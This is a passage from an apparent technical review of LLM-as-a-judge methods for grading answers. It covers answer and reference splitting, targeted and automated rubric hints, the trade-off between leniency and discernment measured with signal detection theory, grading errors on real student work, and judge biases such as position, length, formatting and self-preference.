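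| Method | ASQA: Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite | TruthfulQA: Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini Flash Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the answer | 77.8% | 56.5% | 55.0% | 97.5% | 97.8% | 96.3% |
| Whole answer | 85.0% | 72.0% | 69.8% | 97.0% | 96.8% | 93.0% |
| Split the reference | 97.5% | 93.3% | 86.8% | 98.5% | 97.3% | 95.5% |
| Split both | 90.0% | 80.3% | 75.5% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 96.8% |

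When GPT-4.1 split the answer, it recognized only 16% of the incomplete ASQA answers as incomplete, because every claim in them was true. In a smaller test with Claude models, explicitly asking for completeness didn't fully solve this problem. Splitting the reference raised GPT-4.1's detection rate to 87%, because the judge then had a list of what the answer should contain. On misconceptions, splitting the answer worked at least as well as judging it whole, and clearly better for Gemini Flash Lite.

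The ASQA test favors splitting the reference, because Zhang made the incomplete answers by keeping only half of the reference's content. Omissions in real answers are less clear-cut. When Claude models wrote full answers to 50 of the questions, judges that split the reference marked most of those answers incomplete. Some of the answers probably omitted something in the reference, but a reader might not have noticed that it was missing.

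Zhang also labeled 60 of the answers by hand, more leniently than in the original labels. For example, one answer to a question about the 13th Amendment to the US Constitution gave the date of ratification but not the date Congress passed it, and Zhang accepted it as correct. Whoever sets the standard has to decide whether such an omission should count against an answer. When measured against Zhang's labels, splitting the answer did slightly better than the other methods for all three judges, and splitting the reference did worst.

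## Warning the judge about known errors with targeted hints

The simplest way to tell a judge whether an omission should count against an answer is to write the rule into the prompt. Targeted hints are instructions of this kind that address errors the judge has already made. In several tests they made judges much more accurate on new answers, and a model can write them from a list of past mistakes. But a hint can also raise accuracy just by making the judge more lenient, and such a hint can lower accuracy when more of the answers contain errors.

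### From past errors to instructions

Writing hints takes five steps:

1. Have the judge grade answers that an expert has already graded, and ask it to explain each verdict.
2. Collect the verdicts that differ from the expert's and group them by kind and direction. "Gives 1 point instead of 2 to incomplete explanations" is a useful group, while "grades explanations badly" is too vague to act on.
3. Write one short instruction for each group.
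4. Put the instruction where it applies. If the judge works in stages, this is the stage that makes the error.
5. Grade held-out answers with the old and the new prompt, and count how many verdicts the hint corrected and how many it spoiled.

The last step needs both the number of decisions an edit corrects and the number it spoils, because accuracy shows only the difference between them. *RubricWorld* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an edit that corrects 6 of 20 wrong decisions and spoils 2 of 80 right ones. An edit that corrects 14 and spoils 10 would have the same effect on accuracy, but it is probably worded too broadly, and a narrower version might keep most of the corrections.

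A small test can't rule out serious damage from a hint either. To be 95% sure that a hint spoils at most 8% of right verdicts, the limit in RubricWorld, the test needs at least 36 answers that the judge already got right, even if the hint spoils none of those verdicts (0.92³⁶ is just under 0.05).

### Facts, defaults and lists of error types

Some hints state a fact, such as "0.5 and 1/2 are the same number." These hints are easy to verify and matter only for answers that involve the fact, so they are unlikely to cause new errors, although the judge still has to apply them correctly.

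Other hints give the judge a default assumption to make without checking. The circuit-analysis study, for example, told GPT-4o to assume that a method was valid whenever the final answer was right. A default applies to every answer that meets its condition, including those for which the assumption is false. If a student makes two mistakes that cancel out, a judge that follows this default will accept both.

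A hint can also list types of error to look for, such as wrong signs, wrong units and missing steps. A default often makes the judge more lenient, but a list usually makes it look harder for errors, and it may then report some that don't exist.

A hint can correct a mistake by stating a fact or by giving the judge a default rule. Suppose a judge rejects 9.8 because the reference answer is 9.81. The hint "9.81 rounded to one decimal place is 9.8" would fix this case and similar ones. The hint "Accept answers that are close to the reference" would fix it too, but the judge might then also accept 9.5.

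### Naming the type of error

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models*, ran an early test of hints about error types. They had GPT-4 plant one error in each of 1,800 solutions to math problems. The errors were of nine types, including miscalculations, wrong unit conversions and missing steps. Several models then had to find the first wrong step, with and without information about the error type. The table shows how often four of them succeeded:

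| Judge | GSM8K (grade school), no type | GSM8K, with type | MathQA (harder), no type | MathQA, with type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84.3% | 87.8% | 71.4% | 73.9% |
| GLM-4 | 64.0% | 74.4% | 55.1% | 60.3% |
| Gemini Pro | 35.9% | 56.7% | 23.9% | 39.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 14.7% | 29.4% | 17.3% | 24.8% |

Li and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 45.9%, much of which came from the weaker models. GPT-3.5 doubled its score on GSM8K but still missed seven errors in ten. GPT-4, the best of these models, gained only about 3 points. All of these models are now several generations old.

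Telling a model the error type also tells it that there is an error. In a related task, the models had to correct the solutions. On the grade-school problems, Gemini Pro detected an error in only about 28% of the solutions, and with the plain prompt it corrected 12%. When it was given the error type, it corrected 84%, so it could apparently repair most of the errors once it was told that they existed. A judge in ordinary use doesn't have this information, and if its prompt tells it to look for sign errors, it will look for them in error-free solutions too. Every solution in these two tasks contained an error, so the gains don't show how often hints would cause false alarms.

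In another test by Li and colleagues, half of the solutions were correct, and one prompt warned the models that the solution might contain errors, without naming any. The researchers measured performance by F1 score, which falls with both misses and false alarms. On the grade-school problems, the warning lowered GPT-4's score from 0.875 to 0.805 and GPT-3.5's from 0.759 to 0.543. Only Gemini Pro improved, from 0.705 to 0.740. On MathQA, the small model Llama 2 7B fell from 0.705 to 0.113 because it rejected nearly everything.

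### Letting a model write the rules

Reading hundreds of verdicts and writing rules by hand is slow, so several systems have a model do it. *A LLM-Powered Automatic Grading Framework with Human-Level Guidelines Optimization* (Chu, Shomer and colleagues, 2024) introduced GradeOpt, in which GPT-4o plays three roles. The grader scores a batch of answers and explains each score. The reflector reads the misgraded answers, explains each mistake and suggests a rule. The refiner adds the rule to a list below the expert's rubric or edits an existing rule in that list, but leaves the rubric itself unchanged.

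GradeOpt repeats this with new batches that include more of the answers that are difficult for GPT-4o. It keeps the four lists of rules that do best on a separate validation set, and stops early if the results stop improving. The researchers used 70% of the graded answers to write rules, 10% to choose among them and 20% for the final test. Each question had about 230 to 265 answers, so the rules were chosen using only about 25 of them, and the choice depends partly on luck.

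One of their questions asked teachers what a student probably understood about the height of an object and the length of its shadow. A teacher wrote that the proportions were equal because of "the same time and the same angle of the sun". The expert gave this response 2 points, but GPT-4o gave it 1 because the response cited no evidence from the student's work. GradeOpt then wrote a rule that responses with this kind of explanation should get 2 points even without such evidence, and quoted the teacher's response as an example.

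A successor, CARO, writes a separate rule for each common confusion between two scores. Chu, Copur-Gencturk and colleagues (2026), in *Confusion-Aware Rubric Optimization for LLM-based Automated Grading*, argue that a model writes vague rules when it tries to fix many kinds of error at once. One of their examples is a science question about how a falcon sees a pigeon. A full answer has four steps: light reaches the pigeon, reflects off it and enters the falcon's eyes, and the brain processes the image. An answer with one or two of these steps should get 2 points, and one with none should get at most 1.

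At first, GPT-4o mini gave 1 point to 24 answers that deserved 2. CARO added a rule that any correct step earns 2 points, and these errors fell to 4. But the model then gave 2 points to 9 answers that deserved 1. CARO added a second rule that a vague statement about "seeing" doesn't count as a step, which reduced the new errors to 5, and the old ones did not return. Over the whole process, kappa rose from 0.02 to 0.55.

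RubricWorld, the newest of the three systems, tries to save the cost of testing every rule. It proposes up to five edits at a time, and a small prediction model estimates how many verdicts each would correct and spoil, given the rules already in the prompt. The system then tests only the most promising one. The table shows the accuracy of all three systems on held-out answers, averaged over the questions in each set:

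| Answers | Judge | Original rubric | GradeOpt | CARO | RubricWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers on teaching math | GPT-4o | 67% | 83% | | |
| High school physics | GPT-4o | 83% | 92% | | |
| Teachers on teaching math | GPT-4o mini | 51% | 65% | 72% | |
| High school physics | GPT-4o mini | 58% | 75% | 90% | |
| Elementary school science | GPT-4o mini | 44% | 71% | 73% | |
| Short answers (EIR) | GPT-5 mini | 73% | 83% | | 81% |
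| Student essays (ASAP 2.0) | GPT-5 mini | 18% | 22% | | 47% |
| Short answers (ASAP-SAS) | GPT-5 mini | 8% | 35% | | 39% |

Rules from past errors improved accuracy in every row. This is better evidence than the circuit-analysis study's, because the rules were written without using the test answers. These systems also learned from real answers scored by humans, whereas RAND's prompt optimization relied on synthetic answers and gave poor results.

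The last two rows are less convincing. The essays have six possible scores, so guessing would be right about 17% of the time, and GPT-5 mini started at 18%. On ASAP-SAS, which has four possible scores, the model started far below the 25% expected from guessing. A judge that does this badly has probably misunderstood the scale or the task, and much of the gain may come from correcting that misunderstanding.

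RubricWorld's numbers are also hard to reconcile with its own rules. An edit enters the prompt only if it corrects at least 80% of the errors it targets. On the essays, the edits the system selected for testing corrected an average of only 16%. Few of them can have passed, so it is unclear how five rounds of editing more than doubled the accuracy.

### How a lenient hint can raise accuracy

Suppose a judge checks 80 sound and 20 flawed solutions. It raises 12 false alarms and misses 4 flaws, so it is right 84 times. Most of its errors are false alarms, so someone adds a hint that tells it to accept a solution unless the error is obvious. The judge now raises only 2 false alarms but misses 9 flaws:

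| | Old prompt | With lenient hint |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms among 80 sound solutions | 12 (15%) | 2 (2.5%) |
| Misses among 20 flawed solutions | 4 (20%) | 9 (45%) |
| Accuracy on this set | 84% | 89% |
| Accuracy if half the solutions are flawed | 82.5% | 76.25% |

The hint looks like an improvement of 5 points. But if the judge has the same error rates on a harder assignment, where half of the solutions are flawed, the hint costs more than 6 points. It helps only if more than two-thirds of the solutions are sound:

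$$0.85\,s + 0.80\,(1-s) = 0.975\,s + 0.55\,(1-s) \quad\Rightarrow\quad s = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

Here $s$ is the share of sound solutions, and the two sides are the judge's accuracy without and with the hint.

Whether the hint is worth using also depends on how much harm each kind of error does. On the original set, the hint removes ten false alarms and adds five misses, so it helps overall unless a miss is more than twice as harmful as a false alarm. It suits a practice exercise, where a false alarm confuses a student who was right, but a miss might do too much harm when the judge checks calculations for a bridge.

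In an extreme case from CARO's results on high school physics, accuracy on one of the 11 criteria rose from 15% to 90%, but kappa only went from −0.04 to −0.02. Almost all the answers have the same label on this criterion. The new rules evidently changed which label the model chose most often, but its agreement with the experts remained no better than chance.

Prompts can shift the balance between misses and false alarms even in strong current models. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* had ten models decide whether answers to very difficult questions matched the known correct answers. The models were right 96.5% of the time on average. More detailed prompts barely changed this, but they lowered the share of errors that were misses from 81.3% to 52.4%. With about 21 errors on 600 answers, this is a change from roughly 17 misses and 4 false alarms to 11 misses and 10 false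 alarms.

### Telling better discernment from a different threshold

One can think of a judge as rating how faulty each solution seems and objecting when the rating passes a threshold. A lenient hint raises the threshold, while a hint that improves discernment makes sound and flawed solutions easier to tell apart. Signal detection theory has a measure for each:

$$d' = z(1-\text{miss rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate})$$

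$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[z(1-\text{miss rate}) + z(\text{false-alarm rate})\big]$$

The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 97.5% becomes 1.96. A higher $d'$ means better discernment, and a higher $c$ means the judge objects less readily.

In the example, $c$ rises from 0.10 to 0.92, a large shift toward leniency, while $d'$ rises a little, from 1.88 to 2.09. With only 20 flawed solutions, such a small change in $d'$ could easily be chance. The change also depends on assuming that the ratings follow bell curves, so the two error rates are safer to rely on.

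Mazaheri and Mazaheri (2026), in *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency*, used these measures on three open models that checked math solutions. They began the prompt with an earlier exchange in which the model had checked a different solution and then had to repair any error it found. Compared with an unrelated exchange of the same length, this lowered the false-alarm rate by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points in all 15 combinations of model and wording. The threshold shifted reliably in 13 of the 15, and discernment did not improve reliably in any. However, the test for discernment was half as sensitive, so it could have missed a small gain.

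The earlier exchange moved the threshold even though it was not a hint and contained no request for leniency, which shows how easily text in a prompt can do so unnoticed. But raising fewer false alarms probably made the judge more useful, since 82% of the 50 that the researchers read were plainly wrong.

Judge models differ in how strongly they react to a direct call for leniency. In one test by Mazaheri and Mazaheri, an explicit leniency instruction lowered the false-alarm rate of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B by only 1.8 points, which could be chance. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found a much stronger reaction when it replaced strict safety rules with lenient ones. Four judges changed between 32% and 70.5% of their verdicts, almost always from "unsafe" to "safe", and they changed 30% to 68% even on clear cases. The lenient rules may require some of these changes, but a hint meant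 for borderline answers could still affect many others.

To find out whether a hint improves discernment, one can compare the prompts with and without it at the same false alarm rate. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) recommends asking the judge for a graded verdict, such as a score from 0 to 10, and choosing the cutoff afterwards. In the example, one could choose a cutoff for each prompt so that both raise false alarms on 5% of the sound solutions, and then count the misses. If both prompts have about the same number of misses, the hint only changed the threshold, and a different cutoff with the old prompt would have had the same effect.

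### Hints that fit only the errors behind them

A list of hints covers the mistakes in one set of answers, but other people make different mistakes. Chu and colleagues tested GradeOpt's rules for two questions on answers from more than 1,200 new teachers per question. The rules still helped, but much less than in the original test. On the first question, they raised accuracy from 67% to 70%, compared with 85% to 92% in the original group. On the second, the gain shrank from 19 points to 7.

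For the first question, GradeOpt then revised its rules using 100 answers from the new group, and accuracy rose to 78%. The probabilities GPT-4o assigns to its own scores may also help detect when the rules work poorly, without expert grades. They were lower on the first question than in training, but not on the second, where the rules held up better. Two questions are too few to show that this works in general.

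Rules that closely follow one answer are the most likely to fail on others. GradeOpt's rule about the angle of the sun quotes a single teacher, and it is unclear how a judge should grade a response that mentions a different condition. RubricWorld discards rules that depend on the wording of a particular answer.

A rule can also fit an expert's answer too closely. *Rubricon* (2026), a system that writes rubrics automatically, had a model compare answers with an expert's and turn any flaws into new criteria. These criteria tended to require details that the expert just happened to include, so a judge could penalize an equally good answer for taking another approach.

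### Conflicts and crowded prompts

A new hint's effect can depend on the hints already in the prompt. Pu and colleagues give an example in which the same edit to an essay rubric corrected 41 scores and spoiled 10 when it followed one earlier edit, but corrected 7 and spoiled 23 when it followed a different one. They don't claim to know how common such reversals are, but the example is a good reason to test hints together, as the judge will receive them.

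CARO tries to prevent conflicts by ranking its rules and adding tie-breakers for cases where two rules point to different scores. It also compares this combined set with versions that add a rule for only one confusion. In 93% of runs, the version with the best validation result came from a single-confusion rule. This is partly because CARO proposes up to four such rules for every combined set, so they would win up to 80% of the time even if all the options were equally good.

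Long hints may also be worse than short ones. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) gave small models the correct answers to questions they had failed and asked them to write hints for a second attempt. The hints raised accuracy by an average of only 4.4%. Longer hints brought smaller gains and often contained repetition or unrelated statements. These models had 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and were answering questions rather than judging answers, so a strong judge with carefully written hints may cope better with length.

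General advice can do more damage than a specific hint because it applies everywhere. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, added generic rules to the prompts of two small models and tested each on 30 cases per task. The rules cut Qwen 2.5 7B's successes from 26 to 9 on a task that required answering questions from given sources with citations, but raised them from 4 to 22 on extracting data in a strict format. Llama 3 8B's successes on the citation task rose from 19 to 22 with the same rules.

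Commey also tried guidance that told the models to keep to the required format and sources, but Llama 3 still dropped to 16 on the citation task. These tests also had models doing tasks rather than judging, but a judge has to follow similar instructions about evidence and format. Someone who adds "be thorough and helpful" to a judge's prompt should test the change as carefully as they would test a new marking scheme.

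### Hints that give away the verdict

A hint can also improve a test result by containing the answer. If a prompt states that a solution contains a unit error, the judge can report that error without detecting it. The error types in the experiment by Li and colleagues similarly revealed part of the answer.

The leak can be less obvious when a hint includes examples. GradeOpt's rule about the sun contains a teacher's full response and its score. If the same response appeared in the test, the judge could copy the score from the hint. This is one reason to keep the test answers separate. Graded examples carry the same risk.

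Igitkhanian and Arakelyan guarded against this problem by rejecting any hint that contained the correct answer and asking the model for another, up to three times. If the last hint still contained the answer, they masked the answer. They note that a hint can also give away an answer indirectly, which a filter like this may not detect.

A simple way to check a hint is to try it on a solution without the error it describes. If a hint helps the judge reject a solution with a unit error, adding it should not change the verdict on the same solution with the units corrected. If the judge still reports a unit error, it is repeating the hint.

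### When the model changes

A hint is written for one model's habits, which the next model may not share. If GPT-4o is too strict, a lenient default helps it but would make an already lenient successor miss more errors. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, changing the model shifted the share of errors that were misses by up to 56 percentage points, almost twice as much as the more detailed prompts did. Commey also found that one set of rules helped Llama 3 and hurt Qwen 2.5 on the same task.

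The automated systems avoid this problem by writing rules for each judge separately, but the benefit still varies. In tests by Pu and colleagues, GradeOpt raised GPT-5 mini's accuracy on the EIR short answers from 73% to 83%, but lowered Llama 3.1 8B's from 55% to 54%. GradeOpt, CARO and RubricWorld all tested their rules on the model they were written for, so their results don't show how well hints written for one model would work on a newer one.

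Hints that state facts should hold up best when the judge model changes, because 1/2 equals 0.5 for any judge. A new model may not need them, but they are unlikely to do harm beyond taking up space in the prompt. Hints that set a default need retesting with every new model, on a set with enough flawed answers to show whether the judge now misses more of them. If the expert-graded answers from the original test are still available, one can run the new model on them with and without each hint and remove the hints that no longer help.

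## Errors that remain after the prompt is improved

A judge can still misgrade many answers from real students when its prompt includes a reference answer, a marking scheme and an instruction to reason first. In the cases that researchers have examined closely, the judge often identifies a flaw but gives it more or less weight than the expert does. A stronger model, further training or a program that checks calculations can remove some of these errors, but none of them specifies what a particular expert expects.

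### Exam answers from real students

*RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 224 handwritten answers by high school students to 14 exam problems on topics such as trigonometric functions and sequences. Four judges scored a typed version of each answer. They received the problem and a reference solution that showed how many points a student had earned by each step, and had to reason before scoring. For comparison, the researchers had small language models write another 224 solutions to the same problems, and experts graded these in the same way.

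| Judge | Exact match, students | Exact match, models | Off by 2+ points, students | Off by 2+ points, models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 37.9% | 57.8% | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 37.7% | 67.6% | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.9% | 51.6% | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25.9% | 37.4% | 48.7% | 43.4% |

A second person regraded 50 of the student answers without seeing the first scores. The two people gave the same score 82.0% of the time and never differed by two points or more. With only 50 answers, the true rate of such large differences could be as high as 6%, but even that is far below the rate for any model judge.

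The 224 answers come from only 14 problems, with 16 answers each, so a judge that misreads one marking scheme can get many answers wrong at once. This makes the judges' percentages less certain than they would be if each answer were to a different problem.

### Five attempts to fix the prompt

Mao and colleagues then tried to improve Gemini's grading. In one prompt, they told it to verify every step before scoring. In another, they told it to continue unclear or incomplete reasoning in the student's own direction, to understand what the student meant. They also tried a vote among several agents, and a prompt with two graded student answers to the same problem, one good and one poor.

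| Prompt for Gemini 3 Pro | Exact match | Off by 2+ points |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 37.7% | 28.7% |
| Verify first | 35.3% | 34.8% |
| Continue the student's reasoning | 36.6% | 33.9% |
| Vote among agents | 38.8% | 31.2% |
| Two graded examples | 38.3% | 26.0% |

None of these changes came close to closing the gap between the models and the human graders. Verification added about 14 large errors, which could partly be chance. The graded examples lowered Gemini's exact match on the model-written solutions from 67.6% to 58.5%, perhaps because both examples came from real students.

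The fifth attempt changed the answers instead of the judge's instructions. A model rewrote 72 badly misgraded answers in the style of a textbook, keeping every mistake and omission. Gemini was still off by at least two points on 64 of them. Some of the eight improvements may be due to random variation, since the test included only answers that Gemini had already misgraded.

These results leave open whether another prompt could work. The original prompt and the first two variants told the judge to give credit for correct reasoning "even if presentation could be improved". The prompt about continuing the student's reasoning also asked for the most charitable interpretation. But Gemini had given too many points in all four examples that the researchers published. They did not test a hint to deduct points for missing steps or to stop giving credit after a serious error.

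### Noticing an error but charging too little for it

The researchers sorted Gemini's 64 large errors by cause. In 26 cases, the disagreement was about how severely to penalize a miscalculation. Another 20 involved gaps in the logic, and 18 involved skipped steps or other departures from the expected format.

In one example, a student simplifying a trigonometric function replaced 2 sin x cos x with 2 sin 2x instead of sin 2x. Gemini identified this as a major error but credited most of the work that followed, awarding 11 of 14 points compared with the expert's 2. In another, a student stated that all three sides of a triangle were 3 without showing the algebra. Gemini gave full marks because the answer was right and the missing step was easy to infer, while the expert gave 9 of 14.

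Mao and colleagues suggest a different explanation, that students reason in ways that are hard for language models to predict. They measured the perplexity of Qwen3 8B on the flawed parts of the solutions. Perplexity is higher when text is harder for a model to predict. The average was about 90 for the students' steps and 17 for the models'. Two other models showed the same pattern.

This confirms that the students' text is less predictable, but it doesn't show that unpredictability causes the grading errors. The researchers compared only the averages of the two groups. A better test would check whether Gemini makes larger errors on the more surprising student answers. Transcription from handwriting could also make a text more surprising without changing the reasoning. DeepSeek made nearly as many large errors on model-written solutions as on students', so unfamiliar reasoning can explain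 little of its difficulty with grading.

A simpler explanation may be that the judge doesn't penalize omissions. Students often leave things out, whereas the models were prompted to give clear step-by-step reasoning and all necessary calculations, so such a judge would agree with strict experts more often on the models' solutions. This would also explain why rewriting the students' answers helped so little, because the rewritten versions had the same omissions.

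### Does the judge just prefer familiar text?

Earlier work had already raised the possibility that judges reward familiar text instead of following their instructions. Murugadoss, Poelitz and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, a paper from the 2025 AAAI conference, used perplexity itself as a measure of quality, with no instructions at all. They compared it with three prompts: a general request to rate quality, the name of a criterion such as "fluency", and a full rubric. The table shows the average correlation with human scores across eight datasets:

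| Model | Perplexity | General request | Name of criterion | Full rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | | 0.414 | 0.468 | 0.469 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.295 | 0.299 | 0.349 | 0.367 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.288 | 0.256 | 0.294 | 0.352 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.324 | 0.261 | 0.259 | 0.311 |

GPT-4 Turbo judged almost as well with only the name of the criterion as with the full rubric. For Mistral, perplexity did slightly better than any prompt. On criteria of text quality, perplexity reached an average correlation of 0.51, against 0.44 for prompting. One of those criteria, harmlessness, may have inflated the perplexity average. Its correlation with perplexity was 1.000, probably because it had very few examples.

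On a dataset of reasoning tasks, however, perplexity reached only 0.159 and the full rubric 0.392. A fluent solution can contain a false step, so familiarity is a poor guide to whether the reasoning is correct. The study compared perplexity and the judges' scores with human scores, but not with each other. It therefore shows that humans often rate familiar text highly, but not whether the judges based their scores on familiarity.

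### The opposite error in a university course

Judges can also be too strict about the same things. In *When LLMs Help*, Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had OpenAI's o3-mini grade 30 students' proofs in a computer science course. Each proof had five parts that built on one another. Two copies of the model graded each part with the rubric and the instructor's solution, and a third copy chose the better result. A graduate and an undergraduate teaching assistant graded the same proofs.

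| Agreement on solution quality | Two assistants | Graduate assistant and o3-mini | Undergraduate assistant and o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part A | 96.7% | 100.0% | 96.7% |
| Part B | 100.0% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Part C | 73.3% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| Part D | 70.0% | 66.7% | 46.7% |
| Part E | 93.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

On the last part, o3-mini agreed with each assistant on only 10 of 30 proofs, while the assistants agreed with each other on 28. When o3-mini disagreed with the assistants, it had often found a real mistake but chose a lower rubric category for it. It also deducted points for skipped steps that the course allowed, and sometimes for a method that differed from the instructor's.

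Gemini accepted skipped steps that the experts penalized, while o3-mini penalized skipped steps that the assistants accepted. A general instruction to be stricter or more lenient would therefore help in one setting and hurt in the other. Both judges lacked the local convention about which steps a student may omit. The prompt could state that convention, but Mahinpei and colleagues did not test this, and o3-mini is now an old model.

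### Newer judges that agree with each other

In *Agreement Is Not Validity*, Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues (2026) tested models from the second half of 2026 after an unusually thorough effort to improve the prompt. The judges read transcripts of math tutoring and decided why a student had gone wrong, such as by choosing the wrong operation, misunderstanding a concept or miscalculating. They could also answer that the transcript contained too little information.

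The researchers revised the instructions about ten times, using transcripts that they kept out of the final test. The final prompt included 17 graded examples, and each judge voted over three runs. On 100 new cases, the judges' agreement with the final human labels was moderate:

| Judge | Kappa with the human labels |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.597 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, maximum reasoning | 0.594 |
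| Claude Opus 5 | 0.559 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.524 |

The two researchers who labeled the cases had an initial kappa of only 0.588, so the task is hard for people too. They disagreed on 29 cases, which they settled by discussion. If each researcher prevailed in half of the disputes, each would have matched the final labels in about 85% of cases, for a kappa of roughly 0.79. That comparison favors the researchers, because the final labels came from their own judgments, but it suggests that the models still matched those labels less closely than a single researcher did.

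The three main models agreed with each other much more closely, with kappas of 0.755 to 0.781. They tended to label cases as a misunderstood concept where the humans chose another category. A vote among these models would therefore preserve many of their errors. Cohn and colleagues deliberately included many cases from categories that are hard to tell apart, so agreement might be higher on ordinary transcripts.

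### Biases that warnings reduce

Judges also respond to features of an answer that should not affect the verdict. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tried two remedies. One was a warning in the prompt that described the bias. The other had the judge examine its first verdict for that bias and then decide again. The table shows how often two of their judges chose the right answer or, for answer order, gave the same verdict in both orders:

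| Source of bias | Claude Opus 4.6, plain | Warning | Self-critique | Gemma 4 26B, plain | Warning | Self-critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citations | 78.8% | 90.6% | 84.4% | 51.0% | 74.8% | 65.6% |
| Length | 94.0% | 95.2% | 98.6% | 76.4% | 75.4% | 91.6% |
| Answer order | 87.4% | 85.6% | 91.8% | 83.7% | 86.4% | 87.8% |
| Formatting | 97.6% | 96.8% | 98.4% | 91.2% | 90.8% | 95.6% |

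The warning about invented citations corrected 62 of Claude's 106 errors. Claude's accuracy rose by the equivalent of only 59 of the 500 cases, so the warning must also have made about three correct verdicts wrong. Self-critique corrected only 28 errors but made no correct verdicts wrong. Claude often recognized that a citation was fake and the claim false, but still concluded that its verdict had been unbiased.

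In this test, the wrong answer always had invented citations and the right answer had none, so a judge that always chose the answer without citations would score 100%. The warning may have made Claude check the claims more carefully, or it may only have made it more likely to reject answers with citations, much as a lenient hint changes a judge's threshold. Adding correct answers with genuine citations to the test would show the difference.

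Self-critique works better here than in the mathematical tests described earlier, perhaps because the prompt names the flaw to look for. When the prompt instead asked Claude to look for "any systematic bias", accuracy on invented citations rose to 80.8%. That was less than half the improvement that the specific critique made over the plain prompt.

### Order, formatting, length and the judge's own writing

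Claude Opus 4.6 changed its verdict on 12.6% of pairs when the answers switched places. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) found almost no position bias in five models from 2024 and 2025, but it used a different measure. Soumik gave the judges two identical answers and counted how much more often they preferred the first. The results are compatible because a judge that sometimes favors the first answer and sometimes the second would have little average bias, but could still change its verdict when the order changes.

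The usual precaution of judging each pair in both orders can reduce accuracy if a changed verdict counts as a tie. In Soumik's test on LLMBar, where one answer in each pair is clearly better, this rule lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 73.4% to 62.3% because it discarded verdicts that had been right in one of the two orders.

Formatting had the largest effect in Soumik's tests. When two answers had the same content, Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred the version with headings and lists over plain prose by 76 percentage points. When the models reasoned before judging, this margin fell to 60 points for Gemini and from 68 to 49 for Claude Sonnet 4. In a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five model judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time.

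No strategy reduced length bias in all the models. Llama 3.3 70B preferred padded answers by 44 points, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the shorter versions by 12. A hint against favoring long answers could therefore reduce Llama's bias but worsen Claude's.

Judges may also favor their own writing. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found this preference, along with effects of order and length, in recent models that judge both images and text. According to *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), researchers have linked the preference to how familiar the text is to the judge. If so, hiding the author's name will not remove it, and a judge from another company may also favor the text if it writes in a similar way. A reference answer and a marking scheme don't reliably remove the preference either, as Gemini 2.5 Pro's generous scores for its own proofs showed.

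### Changes that should make no difference

Even the layout of a rubric can affect the scores. Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, listed the same score descriptions in ascending, descending or random order, and replaced the numbers 1 to 5 with letters or Roman numerals. The table shows the correlation with human scores on 2,780 answers:

| Judge | Original | Descending | Random | Letters | Roman numerals |
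|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.569 | 0.585 | 0.596 | 0.564 | 0.575 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.542 | 0.557 | 0.553 | 0.535 | 0.514 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.509 | 0.524 | 0.487 | 0.485 | 0.480 |

Most of the shifts are small, and the researchers don't report how much the scores vary when the prompt stays the same. But on another dataset, random order lowered Qwen3 8B's correlation with GPT-4.1's scores from 0.66 to 0.51. No layout was best for every judge. For example, Roman numerals slightly helped GPT-4o here and hurt both Qwen models.

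A reference answer with a score attached had a stronger effect. When the reference was scored from 1 to 4, DeepSeek-V3 and the Qwen models tended to give the student's answer a similar score. References with full marks (5) led to the most accurate scores and did not pull scores toward 5 in the same way. This is a reason to be careful about including a single mediocre example in a judge's prompt.

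The choice of scale still affects newer models' ratings. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* had ten models rate how toxic sentences were and converted all ratings to a scale from 1 to 7. Ratings given on a scale from −3 to 3 were 0.31 points too high on average. The researchers suggest that the models treated zero as "neutral" instead of as the midpoint between harmless and very toxic. Longer prompts that explained the values reduced the problem, so clearer instructions can largely prevent this error.

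### Changing the model

A different model often changes the results more than a different prompt. On the student exams, the share of large errors ranged from 26.3% to 48.7% across the four judges, compared with 26.0% to 34.8% across Gemini's prompts. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) gives a more extreme example, with 73 claims that judges scored from 1 to 5:

| Compared with the first human | Exact match | Within one point |
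|---|---|---|
| Second human | 58% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 56% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27% | 74% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19% | 56% |

Gemini and Claude gave systematically higher scores, but they and GPT-5 all ranked the systems that produced the claims in the same order as the human did. Any of the three judges would therefore have worked for ranking those systems, but someone who needed the scores themselves would have had to use GPT-5 or correct for the other two judges' leniency.

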